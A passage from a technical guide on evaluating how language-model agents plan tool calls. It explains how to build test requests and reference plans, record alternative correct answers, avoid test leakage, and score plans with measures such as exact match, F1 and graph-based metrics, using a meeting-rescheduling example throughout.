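Fixing confusion between similar tools requires changing the tools themselves. The description of `search_directory` could state that calendar tools do not accept its identifiers. Identifier prefixes such as "em_" and "ct_" let the calendar reject an identifier from the wrong lookup instead of returning a stranger's meeting, though they don't stop the model from choosing that lookup. The error text should then name a tool that the model has, for example "Unknown contact. Call `search_contacts` first."

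Better tool selection does little to prevent missing steps. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), three small open models received suggestions of the correct tools. Among their 138 failed scenarios, a missing call was a main cause in 59 and a wrong tool in only six. A developer can have the application list the actions in the user's request and check that the plan has a call for each one. In the meeting example, this would catch a missing `send_email` call, which checks on individual calls cannot find.

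Agents can make more unnecessary calls when a developer gives them more tools. *MLToolBench* (2026) gave agents an extra set of machine-learning tools without training them to use it. For a Claude model, the share of runs that failed mainly through unnecessary or repeated calls rose from 4.0% to 13.2%. For a Gemini model, failures from misusing a tool's output rose from 4.4% to 12.4%. If the agent writes out its plan, software can delete any call that only reads data and whose result no later step uses, unless the user asked to see that result.

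Sometimes a correct plan fails because of the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, separates agent mistakes from gaps in an API or its wrapper code. A wrapper may leave out fields that the API returns. If the calendar holds two meetings with Dana and the wrapper passes on only the first, even the reference plan can move the wrong one. Before changing the planner, a developer should make the same call directly to the API and compare the result with the wrapper's output.

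## How to build test requests and reference plans

To count failures, or to learn whether a change to the planner reduced them, a developer needs requests whose correct plans are already settled. Building such a set takes five steps:

1. **Fix the catalogue.** Freeze the schemas, the data behind them and the clock. If the test's date moves on to 14 December, "Friday" in the meeting request means another day and the reference plan is wrong.
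2. **Choose plan structures.** Decide how many requests should need a single call, a chain or a branching plan.
3. **Obtain natural requests** that call for those structures.
4. **Record the reference plan and the expected outcome.** For the meeting, the outcome is that Dana's event starts on Friday at 3 pm in a free room and that she has one email about it.
5. **Verify both.** Run the plan on a copy of the data, and have somebody who didn't write it review it.

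The requests can come from a model given a sampled plan, from an existing collection of database questions, or from people who write the request and the plan together.

### Requests written from a sampled plan

TaskBench starts with the plan and then generates a request to match it. Shen and colleagues sampled pieces of up to ten tools from their tool graph, with single tools, chains and branching shapes in the ratio 3:7:8. For each piece, GPT-4 then wrote a request that would need those tools and filled in their arguments.

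In one TaskBench request, the user wants to download an audio file, reduce its background noise, add reverb and combine the result with another file. The reference plan is Audio Downloader, Audio Noise Reduction, Audio Effects, Audio Splicer. The request lists the steps in the same order as the plan and in nearly the same words as the tool names, so a model can get much of the plan right by matching words. The same method might turn `search_contacts` and `send_email` into "Find Dana Reyes in my contacts and send her an email saying I'm late", whereas a real user would write "Tell Dana I'm late".

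Shen and colleagues compared their method with two others. One showed GPT-4 the sampled tools without the links between them, and the other let it choose the tools itself. Three experts rated the results from 1 to 5, using 50 samples from TaskBench:

| Method | Naturalness | Complexity | Match between request and plan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tools with links | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 | 3.85 |
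| Sampled tools without links | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 3.44 |
| GPT-4 chooses the tools | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 | 2.61 |

Sampling gave control over the tasks' structure and made them more complex and more plausible, but it hardly changed how well the plan fulfilled the request. The "naturalness" rating measured whether the combination of tools was typical and relevant to real use, so a highly rated task could still contain leaked tool names.

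Automatic checks and human reviewers removed nearly 40% of the generated tasks. In a random sample of 148 tasks from the dataset, the team found 18 faulty ones (12%). One was to summarize "a long text" that the request didn't include. Another was to find articles on climate change, analyze their sentiment and translate the non-English ones, but its reference plan sent the translator the sentiment result instead of the articles.

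### Requests taken from database questions

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) started from questions people had written about 11 databases. Each question came with a query that answers it, written in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program split the query into parts and mapped each part to a call. For example, a question about schools became two filters, one for magnet schools and one for values above a threshold, followed by a call that retrieves the answer. The team kept a task only if the calls returned the same result as the original query.

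This gives every task a known answer and a reference plan that demonstrably reaches it, but it doesn't prove that the SQL query answered the question correctly.

The benchmark has 2,513 tools in three versions:

| Version | Tools in total | Tools offered per question | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tools such as "filter" and "sort" | 7 | 7 | 2.7 |
| Specialised tools, such as one for each column | 1,256 | 49 | 2.9 |
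| One web endpoint for each question | 1,250 | 125 | 1 |

About half of the tools therefore belong to a version that needs no sequence of calls. The model only has to find the endpoint made for the question and fill in its arguments. When Elder and colleagues replaced all function and argument names with meaningless ones, agents did only slightly worse on these endpoints, but their scores on the other two versions fell to nearly zero. They attribute the difference to the endpoints' detailed descriptions, which can identify the right tool even when its name is hidden.

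The method also favours tasks with one accepted sequence of calls. Elder and colleagues left out nested queries, partly because these can turn into several different sequences. Even the two school filters could run in either order with the same result, yet the comparison with the reference sequence depends on position. Since the queries only read data, they could supply a request to find Dana's meeting but not one to move it.

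### Requests and plans written by people

People can write test requests as users do, without naming the tools and only implying the order of steps. For *PlanningArena*, Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2025) built 300 tasks by hand from more than 200 tool chains. Most have several workable solutions because the tools overlap. If the writer of a task records only the first solution that comes to mind, the scoring will count the others as wrong.

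People also leave out details without noticing. In τ-Bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, one kind of instruction has the user pay with "the credit card" when two are on file, but the benchmark accepts only one. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail.

Writing test requests and reference plans by hand is slow, so many teams let a model do part of the work. In *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026) used one model to draft each plan and GPT-4o to criticise and edit it in up to four passes before experts reviewed it. The editing loop never ran the tools, so it could fix badly linked steps but could not detect when a call that looked correct would return the wrong data.

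For an assistant like the one in the example, a sensible mix is to write the core requests by hand and use sampling to fill in missing structures. A person who sees the user's goal but not the tool list should then rewrite the generated requests, which removes most leaked names.

### Storing more than one right answer

There are four ways to record alternatives, and a good reference usually needs several of them.

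**A set of accepted plans** lists every accepted plan in full, so the meeting plan, which has three valid orders, would have three entries. Cuadron and colleagues did this in their corrected version of τ-Bench, where one airline task now accepts three orders of the same three updates.

**A dependency graph** replaces the fixed order. In the meeting plan, the graph's five arrows allow all three orders without listing them. Nathan and colleagues store each step with a `depends_on` field, and a program rejects any plan whose dependencies form a loop.

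**Accepted values** are the values of an argument that count as correct. `contact_id` has only one, but the start time might be `"2026-12-11T15:00"` or the same time with seconds. For the email's text, a rule works better than a list. For example, the rule could require the message to give the right day and hour.

**Optional calls** are calls that a plan may include or omit. For example, a planner may also call `search_directory`, as long as it doesn't pass the `employee_id` to the calendar. It may take Dana's email address from either lookup.

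Together they give this record:

```
T     = "2026-12-11T15:00" or "2026-12-11T15:00:00"
TEXT  = any message with the day (Friday or 11 December)
        and the hour (3 pm or 15:00)

required
  c1  search_contacts(name = "Dana Reyes")
  c2  list_events(attendee_id = $c1.contact_id)
  c3  find_room(start = T)
  c4  update_event(event_id = $c2.event_id,
                   start = T, room_id = $c3.room_id)
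  c5  send_email(to = $c1.email or $d1.email, body = TEXT)
      after c4 succeeds

optional
  d1  search_directory(name = "Dana Reyes"), at most once

outcome
  ev_907 starts at T in the room that c3 returned
  dana@example.com has received one email
  nothing else has changed
```

A list of accepted plans would need 36 entries to accept the same plans, even if it allowed only one spelling of the time and one wording of the email. There are 3 orders without `d1`, 15 in which `d1` supplies the address, and 18 in which `d1` runs but no other call uses its output. Full lists are best kept for routes that use different calls, as when the catalogue has a second tool that moves a meeting and books a room at once.

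Optional calls should normally only read data. In the τ-Bench runs that Cuadron and colleagues analysed, each extra or missing call cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success on airline tasks by 96% if the call changed data and by 19% if it only read data. Part of the gap arises because τ-Bench compares the final state of a database, which reading doesn't change.

### Requests that should end in a question or a refusal

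Some test requests should lack something the plan needs. The tests behind *Calibration is the Bottleneck* withhold either a function or a parameter. Here are four variants of the meeting request:

| Change | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| The user gives a day but no hour | Ask for the hour. Lookups are fine, but nothing may change. |
| The address book has two people called Dana Reyes | Call `search_contacts`, then ask which one |
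| `update_event` is missing | Say that the meeting can't be moved, and send no email |
| `send_email` is missing | Move the meeting and say that Dana hasn't been told |

The reference plan in the last row is a judgment call. Someone might reasonably prefer an assistant that asks before doing half the job, in which case the reference should accept either plan. In the second row, the gap appears only after a lookup, so the right plan is one call followed by a question. The test also needs a scripted answer to that question if the assistant is to finish the task.

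The test set should also include the complete version of each of these requests. Otherwise a planner that always asks a clarifying question would score well without being tested on requests that need none.

The reference should record the question or refusal, not just that the data should stay unchanged. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wanted to return two orders. The agent passed the customer to a human without calling the return tool and got full marks, because the expected data was also unchanged. A reference plan can also include an action that shouldn't happen. In a τ-Bench airline task, the reference plan included a $150 certificate for a delay, although policy allows compensation only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither.

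### What wrong reference plans do to scores

Suppose a share `f` of the references is wrong. A planner gets a share `a` of the sound tasks right, and on the faulty ones it reproduces the reference's mistake with frequency `g`:

```
score = (1 - f) * a + f * g
```

If 12% of tasks are faulty, as in TaskBench, a planner with `a` = 0.95 that repeats none of the mistakes in them scores 83.6%, while a worse planner with `a` = 0.85 that repeats 80% of them scores 84.4%. The worse planner can easily score higher this way if it also wrote the references, because it will tend to repeat its own mistakes. GPT-4 wrote TaskBench's tasks and also had the best overall tool-selection scores in all three of its domains. It may simply have been the best model of its time, but we can't tell from the benchmark whether that explains its scores.

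Corrections to τ-Bench show how large the effect can be. These are averages of three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks after Cuadron and colleagues clarified both the users' instructions and the reference plans. The table doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed to the new ranking.

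### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Published audits count different things, so their percentages aren't comparable:

| Benchmark | Auditor | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, airline | Cuadron and colleagues | Instruction lacks detail | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| τ-Bench, retail | Cuadron and colleagues | Instruction lacks detail | 53 of 115 (46%) |
| τ-Bench, airline | Princeton | Any known fault in grading or task | 24 of 50 (48%) |
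| BFCL v4 | Vaghasiya and colleagues | Verdict differs from experts' | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| τ²-Bench, retail | Vaghasiya and colleagues | Verdict differs from experts' | 11 of 112 (10%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Vaghasiya and colleagues | Verdict differs from experts' | 12 of 89 (13%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Vaghasiya and colleagues | Verdict differs from experts' | 29 of 95 (31%) |

The count of 24 comes from Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page. Its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers only the other 26 tasks. The excluded tasks have faults such as wrong passenger details, answers that break the airline's policy, and past dates that make the requested action impossible.

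Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 runs and found 92 wrong verdicts, or 18.5%. A verdict can be wrong because of a faulty checker or a judge's mistake as well as a wrong reference plan, so 18.5% is not the share of wrong plans. They also tested only one model per benchmark and were introducing their own benchmark. Still, some of the errors were clearly in the reference. In one case, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the reference answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled flights.

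Sierra, the company behind τ-Bench, has since incorporated many corrections from outside audits into *𝜏³-Bench*, including fixes to wrong expected actions. EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, a guide to running the new version, reports more than 75 task fixes. Scores from before and after these changes are not comparable.

A small team can run a similar audit. For CONFETTI, a set of 506 conversational function-calling entries, *Switchcraft* (2026) describes giving GPT-5 the conversation, the functions and the reference call. GPT-5 flagged entries as wrong, and a person accepted, declined or edited each proposed correction. Somebody should also read a random sample of the unflagged entries, since the model may make the same mistake as the reference. *AsyncTool* (2026) lists three recurring errors in its draft references: misreading the starting situation, skipping a prerequisite call, and giving arguments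 in a format the tool doesn't accept. A schema check can miss the first two, so the reviewer has to run the plan.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

Leakage means that a model was exposed to the test, or something very close to it, before being evaluated. A public benchmark can end up in the training data of later models, which then score higher without planning any better. Live API-Bench's call sequences were new, but the questions and SQL queries behind them were already public.

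Leakage can also happen within one project. PlanningArena used model agents to expand 300 handmade tasks to 4,500 by producing variations of them. If some variations of a task appear in the prompt as worked examples and others appear in the test, the test measures recall. All variations of a task therefore have to stay on the same side of the split.

Fresh tasks help most against memorized answers. FuncBenchGen generates such tasks, and *τ²-Bench* automatically assembles its telecom tasks from a small set of reusable parts. With a fixed test set, a developer can keep part of it private and make a second copy with new names, dates and identifiers. In the meeting example, the developer could also change the calendar to take `employee_id`, which makes `search_directory` the right lookup and `search_contacts` the distractor. A much lower score on the copy suggests that the planner had learned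 the answers. Repeating a known reference error is also evidence of this, so a model that answers $1,628 to the flight question has probably seen the answer key.

### A checklist for variety

The test set should have enough tasks of each kind to score each kind separately, because a single average hides the differences between them. GPT-4 got the whole plan graph right on 67% of 6,281 TaskBench tasks, but a third of the tasks needed only one tool, and on the rest it got 53% right. With 50 tasks of one kind, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

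- **Depth:** Include plans of depth 1, 2, 3, 4 and more. "Is a room free on Friday at 3 pm?" has depth 1, "Tell Dana I'm late" has depth 2, and the full meeting request has depth 4. Vary the number of calls separately, so that a long plan isn't always a deep one.
- **Branching:** Include independent calls, plain chains, one result that feeds several calls (as `c1` does) and one call that needs several results (as `c4` does). In PlanningArena, GPT-4o scored 61.2% on plans where several calls feed one, but 18.6% on one of the shapes where several calls feed several others.
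- **Catalogue size:** Run the same requests with 6, 50 and several hundred tools. On Live API-Bench's single-call questions, a GPT-4o agent completed 50% with the full selection and 71% after Elder and colleagues removed 90% of the tools.
- **Distractors:** Run each request without distractors, with unrelated tools, and with tools like `search_directory` whose inputs and outputs would fit the plan. Keep the catalogue the same size in all three, or the effect of similarity will be mixed up with the effect of size.

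## How to compare a plan with a reference plan

Given a reference plan for each request, a program can score a planner's output in a fraction of a second without calling any tool. It should first reject plans that no software could run, then measure how much each remaining plan has in common with the reference.

### Checks that need no reference

Five checks use only the plan and the schemas, so a developer can also run them on live requests, where nobody has written down the right answer:

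| Check | What would fail it in the meeting example |
|---|---|
| The output parses as a list of calls | A missing bracket, or a paragraph of advice instead of calls |
| Every tool exists | `get_events(...)` |
| Every call has its required arguments and no unknown ones | `find_room()` |
| Every value has the right type | `attendee_id = 481` |
| Every output reference names an earlier call and a field that it returns | `$c4.event_id` in `c2`, or `$c1.contcat_id` |

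For an output reference, the program checks the type of the returned field. If the schemas don't list return fields, it can still check that the reference points to an earlier call. Basu and colleagues used a similar validator on the synthetic part of NESTFUL to check for invented tools, invented parameters and missing required parameters before they ran the sequences.

Plans that fail these checks should count as failures rather than be left out of the average. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) scored plans from five models but excluded any output its program could not parse. That makes sense in a study of how well language models judge plans, but it inflates weak planners' scores. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, averaged 65.5% on hard requests across the 3,299 of its 3,808 outputs that were included. Counting the excluded outputs as zero would lower its average to about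 57%.

The reference plan, the skipped-lookup plan and the wrong-lookup plan all pass the five checks. The invented identifier "dana_reyes" is a string, as the schema requires, and `$w1.employee_id` names a real field of an earlier call.

A developer with a tool graph can add a sixth check. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning with tool graphs, defines an edge legality rate, which measures whether the graph allows each step from one tool in the list to the next. This works for chains, but neighbouring calls in a branching plan may be unrelated. The reference plan for the meeting has four steps from one tool to the next, and a graph that links fields by meaning allows only two of them. For example, `list_events` comes just before `find_room` but passes nothing to it. Checking the links that the plan uses avoids this problem.

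### Matching call by call

The simplest comparison asks whether each call equals the one in the reference. Comparing the text directly would be too strict, because a model may add spaces, use other quotation marks or list the arguments in another order. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the 2025 paper on the benchmark of that name, therefore compares abstract syntax trees. A parser turns each call into a small tree with the function's name at the top and the arguments below it, which removes these differences. The checker then compares the arguments with lists of accepted values. For a model's call `g` and a reference call `e`, the rule is roughly this:

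```
match(g, e) = 1  if g and e use the same tool,
                 g has every required argument and no unexpected one,
                 and each value in g is on e's list of accepted values
            = 0  otherwise
```

If a request needs several independent calls, their order doesn't matter, so the checker has to match the model's calls to the reference calls. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the scoring code of eight evaluation tools and found that BFCL and two others pair calls greedily, taking the first pair that fits. Greedy pairing can reject a correct answer. Suppose the reference has two calls to `find_room`, one that accepts 3 pm or 4 pm and one that accepts only 3 pm. The model asks for 3 pm and then 4 pm. A greedy checker pairs the model's 3 pm call with the first reference call, which leaves the 4 pm call with no match. The best one-to-one matching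 swaps the pairs, and both calls pass. Arora and colleagues' library looks for that matching.

Comparing output references takes one more step because a model may label its calls differently from the reference plan. For example, `$a2.contact_id` in the model's plan may mean the same as `$c1.contact_id` in the reference plan. The checker should first pair the calls, then verify that each output reference points to the same field of the paired call.

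Exact match extends the rule to the whole plan:

```
exact match = 1  if both plans have the same number of calls
                 and match(g_i, e_i) = 1 at every position i
            = 0  otherwise
```

Published exact-match scores often cover only part of the plan. *GRAFT* compares the tools and their order. He and colleagues compare only the tools' names, whereas DisasterBench also compares inputs, outputs and dependencies. Exact-match scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

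Exact match also doesn't show how close a failed plan came to the reference. He et al. report a second measure, inclusion, which is the share of the reference's tools that appear in the model's plan. On vague requests, Claude 3.7 included 55.4% of the necessary tools on average but chose exactly the right set only 13.5% of the time. Inclusion doesn't penalize unnecessary tools, so a model that called every tool in the catalogue would score 100%.

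### Separate scores for tools, links and arguments

For TaskBench, Shen and colleagues treat each plan as a set of items and use F1, a standard score that penalises both missing and extra items:

```
precision P = items in both plans / items in the model's plan
recall    R = items in both plans / items in the reference plan
F1          = 2PR / (P + R)
```

They apply it to four kinds of item:

| Score | What counts as an item |
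|---|---|
| Node F1 | A tool |
| Edge F1 | A link, meaning a pair of a source tool and a target tool |
| Parameter-name F1 | A tool with the name of one of its parameters |
| Name-and-value F1 | A tool, a parameter name and its value |

Shen and colleagues also use normalised edit distance, but only for chains, where the order of the tools is fixed. Edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turns the model's list of tools into the reference's list, where each edit adds, removes or replaces one tool. A common way to normalise it is to divide by the length of the longer list, so that 0 means the lists are identical and 1 means they are as different as possible.

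GPT-4's results show why one number is not enough:

| Tools | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Parameter names | Names and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (AI models) | 81.5 | 54.7 | 77.3 | 60.9 |
| Multimedia | 90.9 | 69.3 | 87.1 | 72.3 |
| Everyday services | 96.9 | 80.5 | 97.0 | 71.1 |

GPT-4 is old, and current models would score higher, but the gaps between the columns are still informative. For everyday services, GPT-4 nearly always chose the right tools and parameters but filled in far fewer of the values correctly. In branching plans for these services, its node F1 was 96.4 and its edge F1 only 42.0. Part of that gap probably comes from the benchmark. TaskBench lets any everyday tool follow any other, so the links used in the reference plan may not be clear from the request.

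The F1 scores are also much higher than the share of plans that were completely right. GPT-4 got the whole graph right for 60% of tasks with three tools, 39% with six and 25% with eight.

### AgentJudgeBench's four scores

Verma and colleagues needed a rule-based score for each plan, against which they could compare the verdicts of model judges. They calculate four scores between 0 and 1 and, where they want a single number, take the mean:

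```
tools      = 1 - (extra tools + missing tools) / tools in the reference
             (or 0, if that is negative)

parameters = average over the calls in the model's plan, where a call gets
               1    if it has the same argument names as the reference
               0.5  if it has all of those names and some extra ones
               0    if a name is missing or the reference lacks this tool

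position   = positions where both plans have the same tool
             / calls in the reference

coverage   = reference tools that the model's plan uses
             / tools in the reference
```

The four scores overlap. A missing tool lowers both the tool score and the coverage score, and if it is missing from the start of the plan, it also shifts every later call out of position. The parameter score does not depend on the values of the parameters.

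The tool and coverage scores count each tool once, however often the plan calls it, and the position score leaves out any calls after the end of the reference plan. If a planner added a second, identical `send_email` call to the end of the meeting plan, Dana would get the message twice, but the plan would still score 1.0 on all four measures.

### Matching parts of a graph

Position scores penalise harmless reordering. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, avoid this by comparing the plan with every order that the reference graph allows. Their benchmark, WorFBench, describes steps in words, so their program first has to match the plan's steps to the reference steps. It turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares the lists, and discards pairs whose similarity is below a threshold. It then finds the best one-to-one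 matching among the remaining pairs.

It calculates two scores from the matched steps:

```
l = the most matched steps that appear in an allowed order,
    ignoring any steps between them
k = the size of the largest set of matched steps whose links
    are the same in both graphs

chain F1:  P = l / steps in the model's plan,  R = l / steps in the reference
graph F1:  P = k / steps in the model's plan,  R = k / steps in the reference
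```

Suppose a plan has all five meeting calls in the reference order but writes `attendee_id = "dana_reyes"` instead of using the result of `search_contacts`. Every step is present and in an allowed order, so `l` is 5 and the chain F1 is 1. But the link from `search_contacts` to `list_events` is missing. The largest set of calls with identical links must leave out one of those two, so `k` is 4 and the graph F1 is 0.8.

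On function-calling tasks, GPT-4 scored 74.9 on chains and 62.1 on graphs. It was evidently better at putting steps in an acceptable order than at working out which steps depend on which.

Large graphs can have an enormous number of valid orders, so Qiao and colleagues compare at most 20. Matching steps by meaning is risky when the steps are API calls. "Find a person in the user's contacts" and "Find an employee in the company directory" are similar enough that a program might accept the wrong lookup as the right one. Matching API calls by the tool's name is safer.

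### Three meeting plans, scored

The table below compares three plans with the reference. The first is correct and differs from the reference only by moving `find_room` to the front. The other two are the faulty plans described earlier. One skips the contact lookup and invents Dana's identifier and email address, and the other looks her up in the company directory. The links are the four data dependencies. They exclude the order-only dependency between `update_event` and `send_email`. Steps match by tool name.

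| Measure | Correct, `find_room` first | Skipped lookup | Wrong lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Node F1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Edge F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Edit distance (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Parameter-name F1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Name-and-value F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| WorFBench chain F1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| WorFBench graph F1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
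| Tools | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Position | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Mean of the last four** | **0.85** | **0.65** | **0.75** |

The main results come from these sums:

```
Correct, find_room first
  position   same tool at positions 4 and 5 only     2/5 = 0.4
  mean       (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 1) / 4                       = 0.85

Skipped lookup
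  node F1    P = 4/4, R = 4/5    2(1)(0.8) / 1.8         = 0.89
  edge F1    P = 2/2, R = 2/4    2(1)(0.5) / 1.5         = 0.67
  tools      1 - (0 extra + 1 missing)/5                 = 0.8
  mean       (0.8 + 1 + 0 + 0.8) / 4                     = 0.65

Wrong lookup
  node F1    P = 4/5, R = 4/5                            = 0.8
  edge F1    P = 2/4, R = 2/4                            = 0.5
  tools      1 - (1 extra + 1 missing)/5                 = 0.6
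  mean       (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 4                 = 0.75
```

For the name-and-value score, the reference plan has eight values. The skipped-lookup plan has seven values and the wrong-lookup plan has eight, with five right in each.

Exact match gives the correct plan the same score as the faulty ones. Edit distance even ranks the correct plan last, because moving a call takes two edits (removing it and adding it elsewhere), while each faulty plan needs only one.

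The mean of four scores ranks the correct plan first among these plans, at 0.85, but only narrowly. The wrong-lookup plan gets 0.75, although it can move a stranger's meeting without any error. The skipped-lookup plan invents two values but still gets a full parameter score because its argument names are right. The earlier plan with all five calls and an invented `attendee_id` gets a mean of 1.0, higher than the correct plan, because all its tools, argument names and positions are right.

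Partial credit is therefore not a probability of success. The wrong-lookup plan scores 0.75 but fails every time. Depending on the calendar, it either returns an error or moves the wrong meeting.

An average F1 over many plans doesn't show how many of them work. Suppose that one planner writes ten five-call plans, each with one wrong tool, and none of them works. Its average node F1 is 0.8. Another planner writes eight perfect plans and two with no correct tools, and its average is also 0.8. Anyone who reports an average F1 should also report how many plans were completely right.

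### Agreement with human judgement

Shen and colleagues compared TaskBench's ranking of language models with people's ranking of the same models. They report average correlations of 0.89 (Kendall's τ) and 0.78 (Spearman's ρ), where 1 means identical rankings. Kendall's coefficient is normally lower than Spearman's for rankings that agree this well, but here it is higher for all three sets of tools, so the labels may be swapped. Either way, the rankings are similar, which supports using the scores to compare how well models plan. It doesn't support using them to judge whether a particular plan is right, because a measure that penalised every model equally for harmless reordering would still rank the models correctly.

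Verma and colleagues tested their scores on individual plans. They chose 120 hard requests, 20 for each of six plan structures, and deliberately included many plans with imperfect scores. For each plan, an annotator saw the request, the tools, the model's calls, the reference and the four scores, and agreed or disagreed with each score:

| Score | Agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 111 of 120 | 92.5% |
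| Parameters | 99 of 120 | 82.5% |
| Position | 117 of 120 | 97.5% |
| Coverage | 118 of 120 | 98.3% |
| All four | 445 of 480 | 92.7% |

In about 16 of the 21 disagreements over parameters, the model supplied extra arguments that the schema allowed but the reference didn't include. The rule scores such a call 0.5, but the annotator considered it correct. In the rest, the rule was too lenient. The nine disagreements over tools involved reasonable extra calls or tools that do the same job under different names, such as `validate_jurisdictional_limits` and `assess_jurisdictional_limits`.

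The study supports using the rules, but the 92.7% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one person judged each plan, and that person saw the score first, which tends to raise agreement. Each judge was also asked whether the score was right, not whether the plan would work. Someone can accept that two calls are out of position and still think the plan is fine.

Verma and colleagues describe such a case. A user asks whether a card payment was unusual. The reference plan checks the time of the payment, then the amount, then combines the two results. Llama-3.3-70B checked the amount first. The two checks are independent, so this order is just as good, but the position score was 0.33 and the mean was 0.83.

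How closely a plan matches the reference may not reflect its quality. In their results, GPT-5.4 averaged 82.0% on easy requests, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 89.3%. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at these tasks, or it may have found other good plans or added reasonable calls. Comparison with a single reference can't distinguish these explanations.

### Planning scored apart from tool use

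A single overall score can also hide which part of the work a model does badly. *OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores the plan and the tool calls separately. In the system it tests, one model divides a request into tasks and assigns them to specialist models, which call the tools.

For the plan, they used graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another. They divide it by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. A wrong choice of specialist has a weight of 0.8 and a wrong task status 0.2, weights that Ahn and colleagues say they did not derive from data. For the calls, they scored the tools, argument names and values with F1. These are some of the results in English:

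| Model | Planning | Function calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.850 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.773 | 0.885 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.583 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.462 | 0.752 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 0.057 | 0.534 |

GPT-5 wrote calls nearly as well as Qwen3-32B but planned much worse. A developer who looked only at its calls would miss the planning problem. GPT-5 might have planned better with more reasoning effort.

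One of the two scores may not be enough. They correlate at 0.92 across the 16 models tested in English, but much of this correlation is due to EXAONE. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.67.

The function-call scores also leave out some failures, because they cover only the cases where a model correctly went ahead with a call. A separate score measures whether the model chose correctly between calling a tool, refusing, and asking for information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best planner, got 0.724 on that score, one of the lowest results.

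### When to use each measure

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting plans that can't run | The five checks without a reference | They miss wrong but well-formed values |
| Testing a request with only one right plan | Exact match with accepted values | It gives no credit for a near miss |
| Testing whether new tool descriptions help | Node F1 | It ignores links and values |
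| Testing whether results reach the right calls | Edge F1 and name-and-value F1 | They need correct links in the reference |
| Finding where a chain goes wrong | Number of correct calls before the first mistake | Harmless reordering can make it zero |
| Comparing whole branching plans | Graph F1 | It doesn't check values |

A developer who changes a planner should choose the measure before looking at the results, because with a dozen measures available, almost any change will improve the score on at least one.

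### Comparing free text

Exact comparison works for identifiers, but few correct emails will have the same wording as the reference. Counting shared words is a poor substitute. ROUGE-1, one of the measures that Shen and colleagues use for written descriptions of steps, is the F1 score for single words. Here it is for two possible emails, compared with "Our meeting is now on Friday 11 December at 3 pm":

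| Email | Shared words | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our meeting is now on Friday 11 December at 4 pm" | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | No |
| "Hi Dana, we're moving to 3 pm this Friday" | 3 of 9 | 0.30 | Yes |

The wrong email scores three times as high as the right one. Measures that compare meaning handle paraphrases better, but they can also score the wrong email higher, because two sentences that differ only in the hour are about the same thing.

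A better method is to check the facts that matter. For the email, a program can extract the day and hour and compare them with the meeting's new time. It should also look for contradictions, because "not 2 pm but 3 pm" and "not 3 pm but 2 pm" contain the same two times.

Ahn and colleagues compare arguments in three stages. Their program first looks for an exact match, then checks the type and pattern against the tool's description. Three language models judge any values that are still undecided, and the program averages their scores. The models agreed fairly well with human annotators (κ = 0.63). Before using a model, a developer should convert values that can be written in several standard ways, such as dates and phone numbers, to one format, so that the model judges only real differences in wording.

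### Giving credit to valid alternatives

The scoring program should use the record of accepted answers described earlier (a dependency graph, accepted values and optional calls). It should first set aside optional calls, so that an extra `search_directory` doesn't lower precision or shift the other calls, but keep any output that another call uses. Dana's email address is an accepted value from either lookup, so `to = $w1.email` in the wrong-lookup plan is correct. Counting it as correct raises that plan's name-and-value F1 from 0.63 to 0.75. The plan still fails, as it should, because an `employee_id` is not an accepted value for `attendee_id`.

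To score the order, a program can check the dependencies directly:

```
order score = dependencies whose first call comes before the second
              / dependencies in the reference
```

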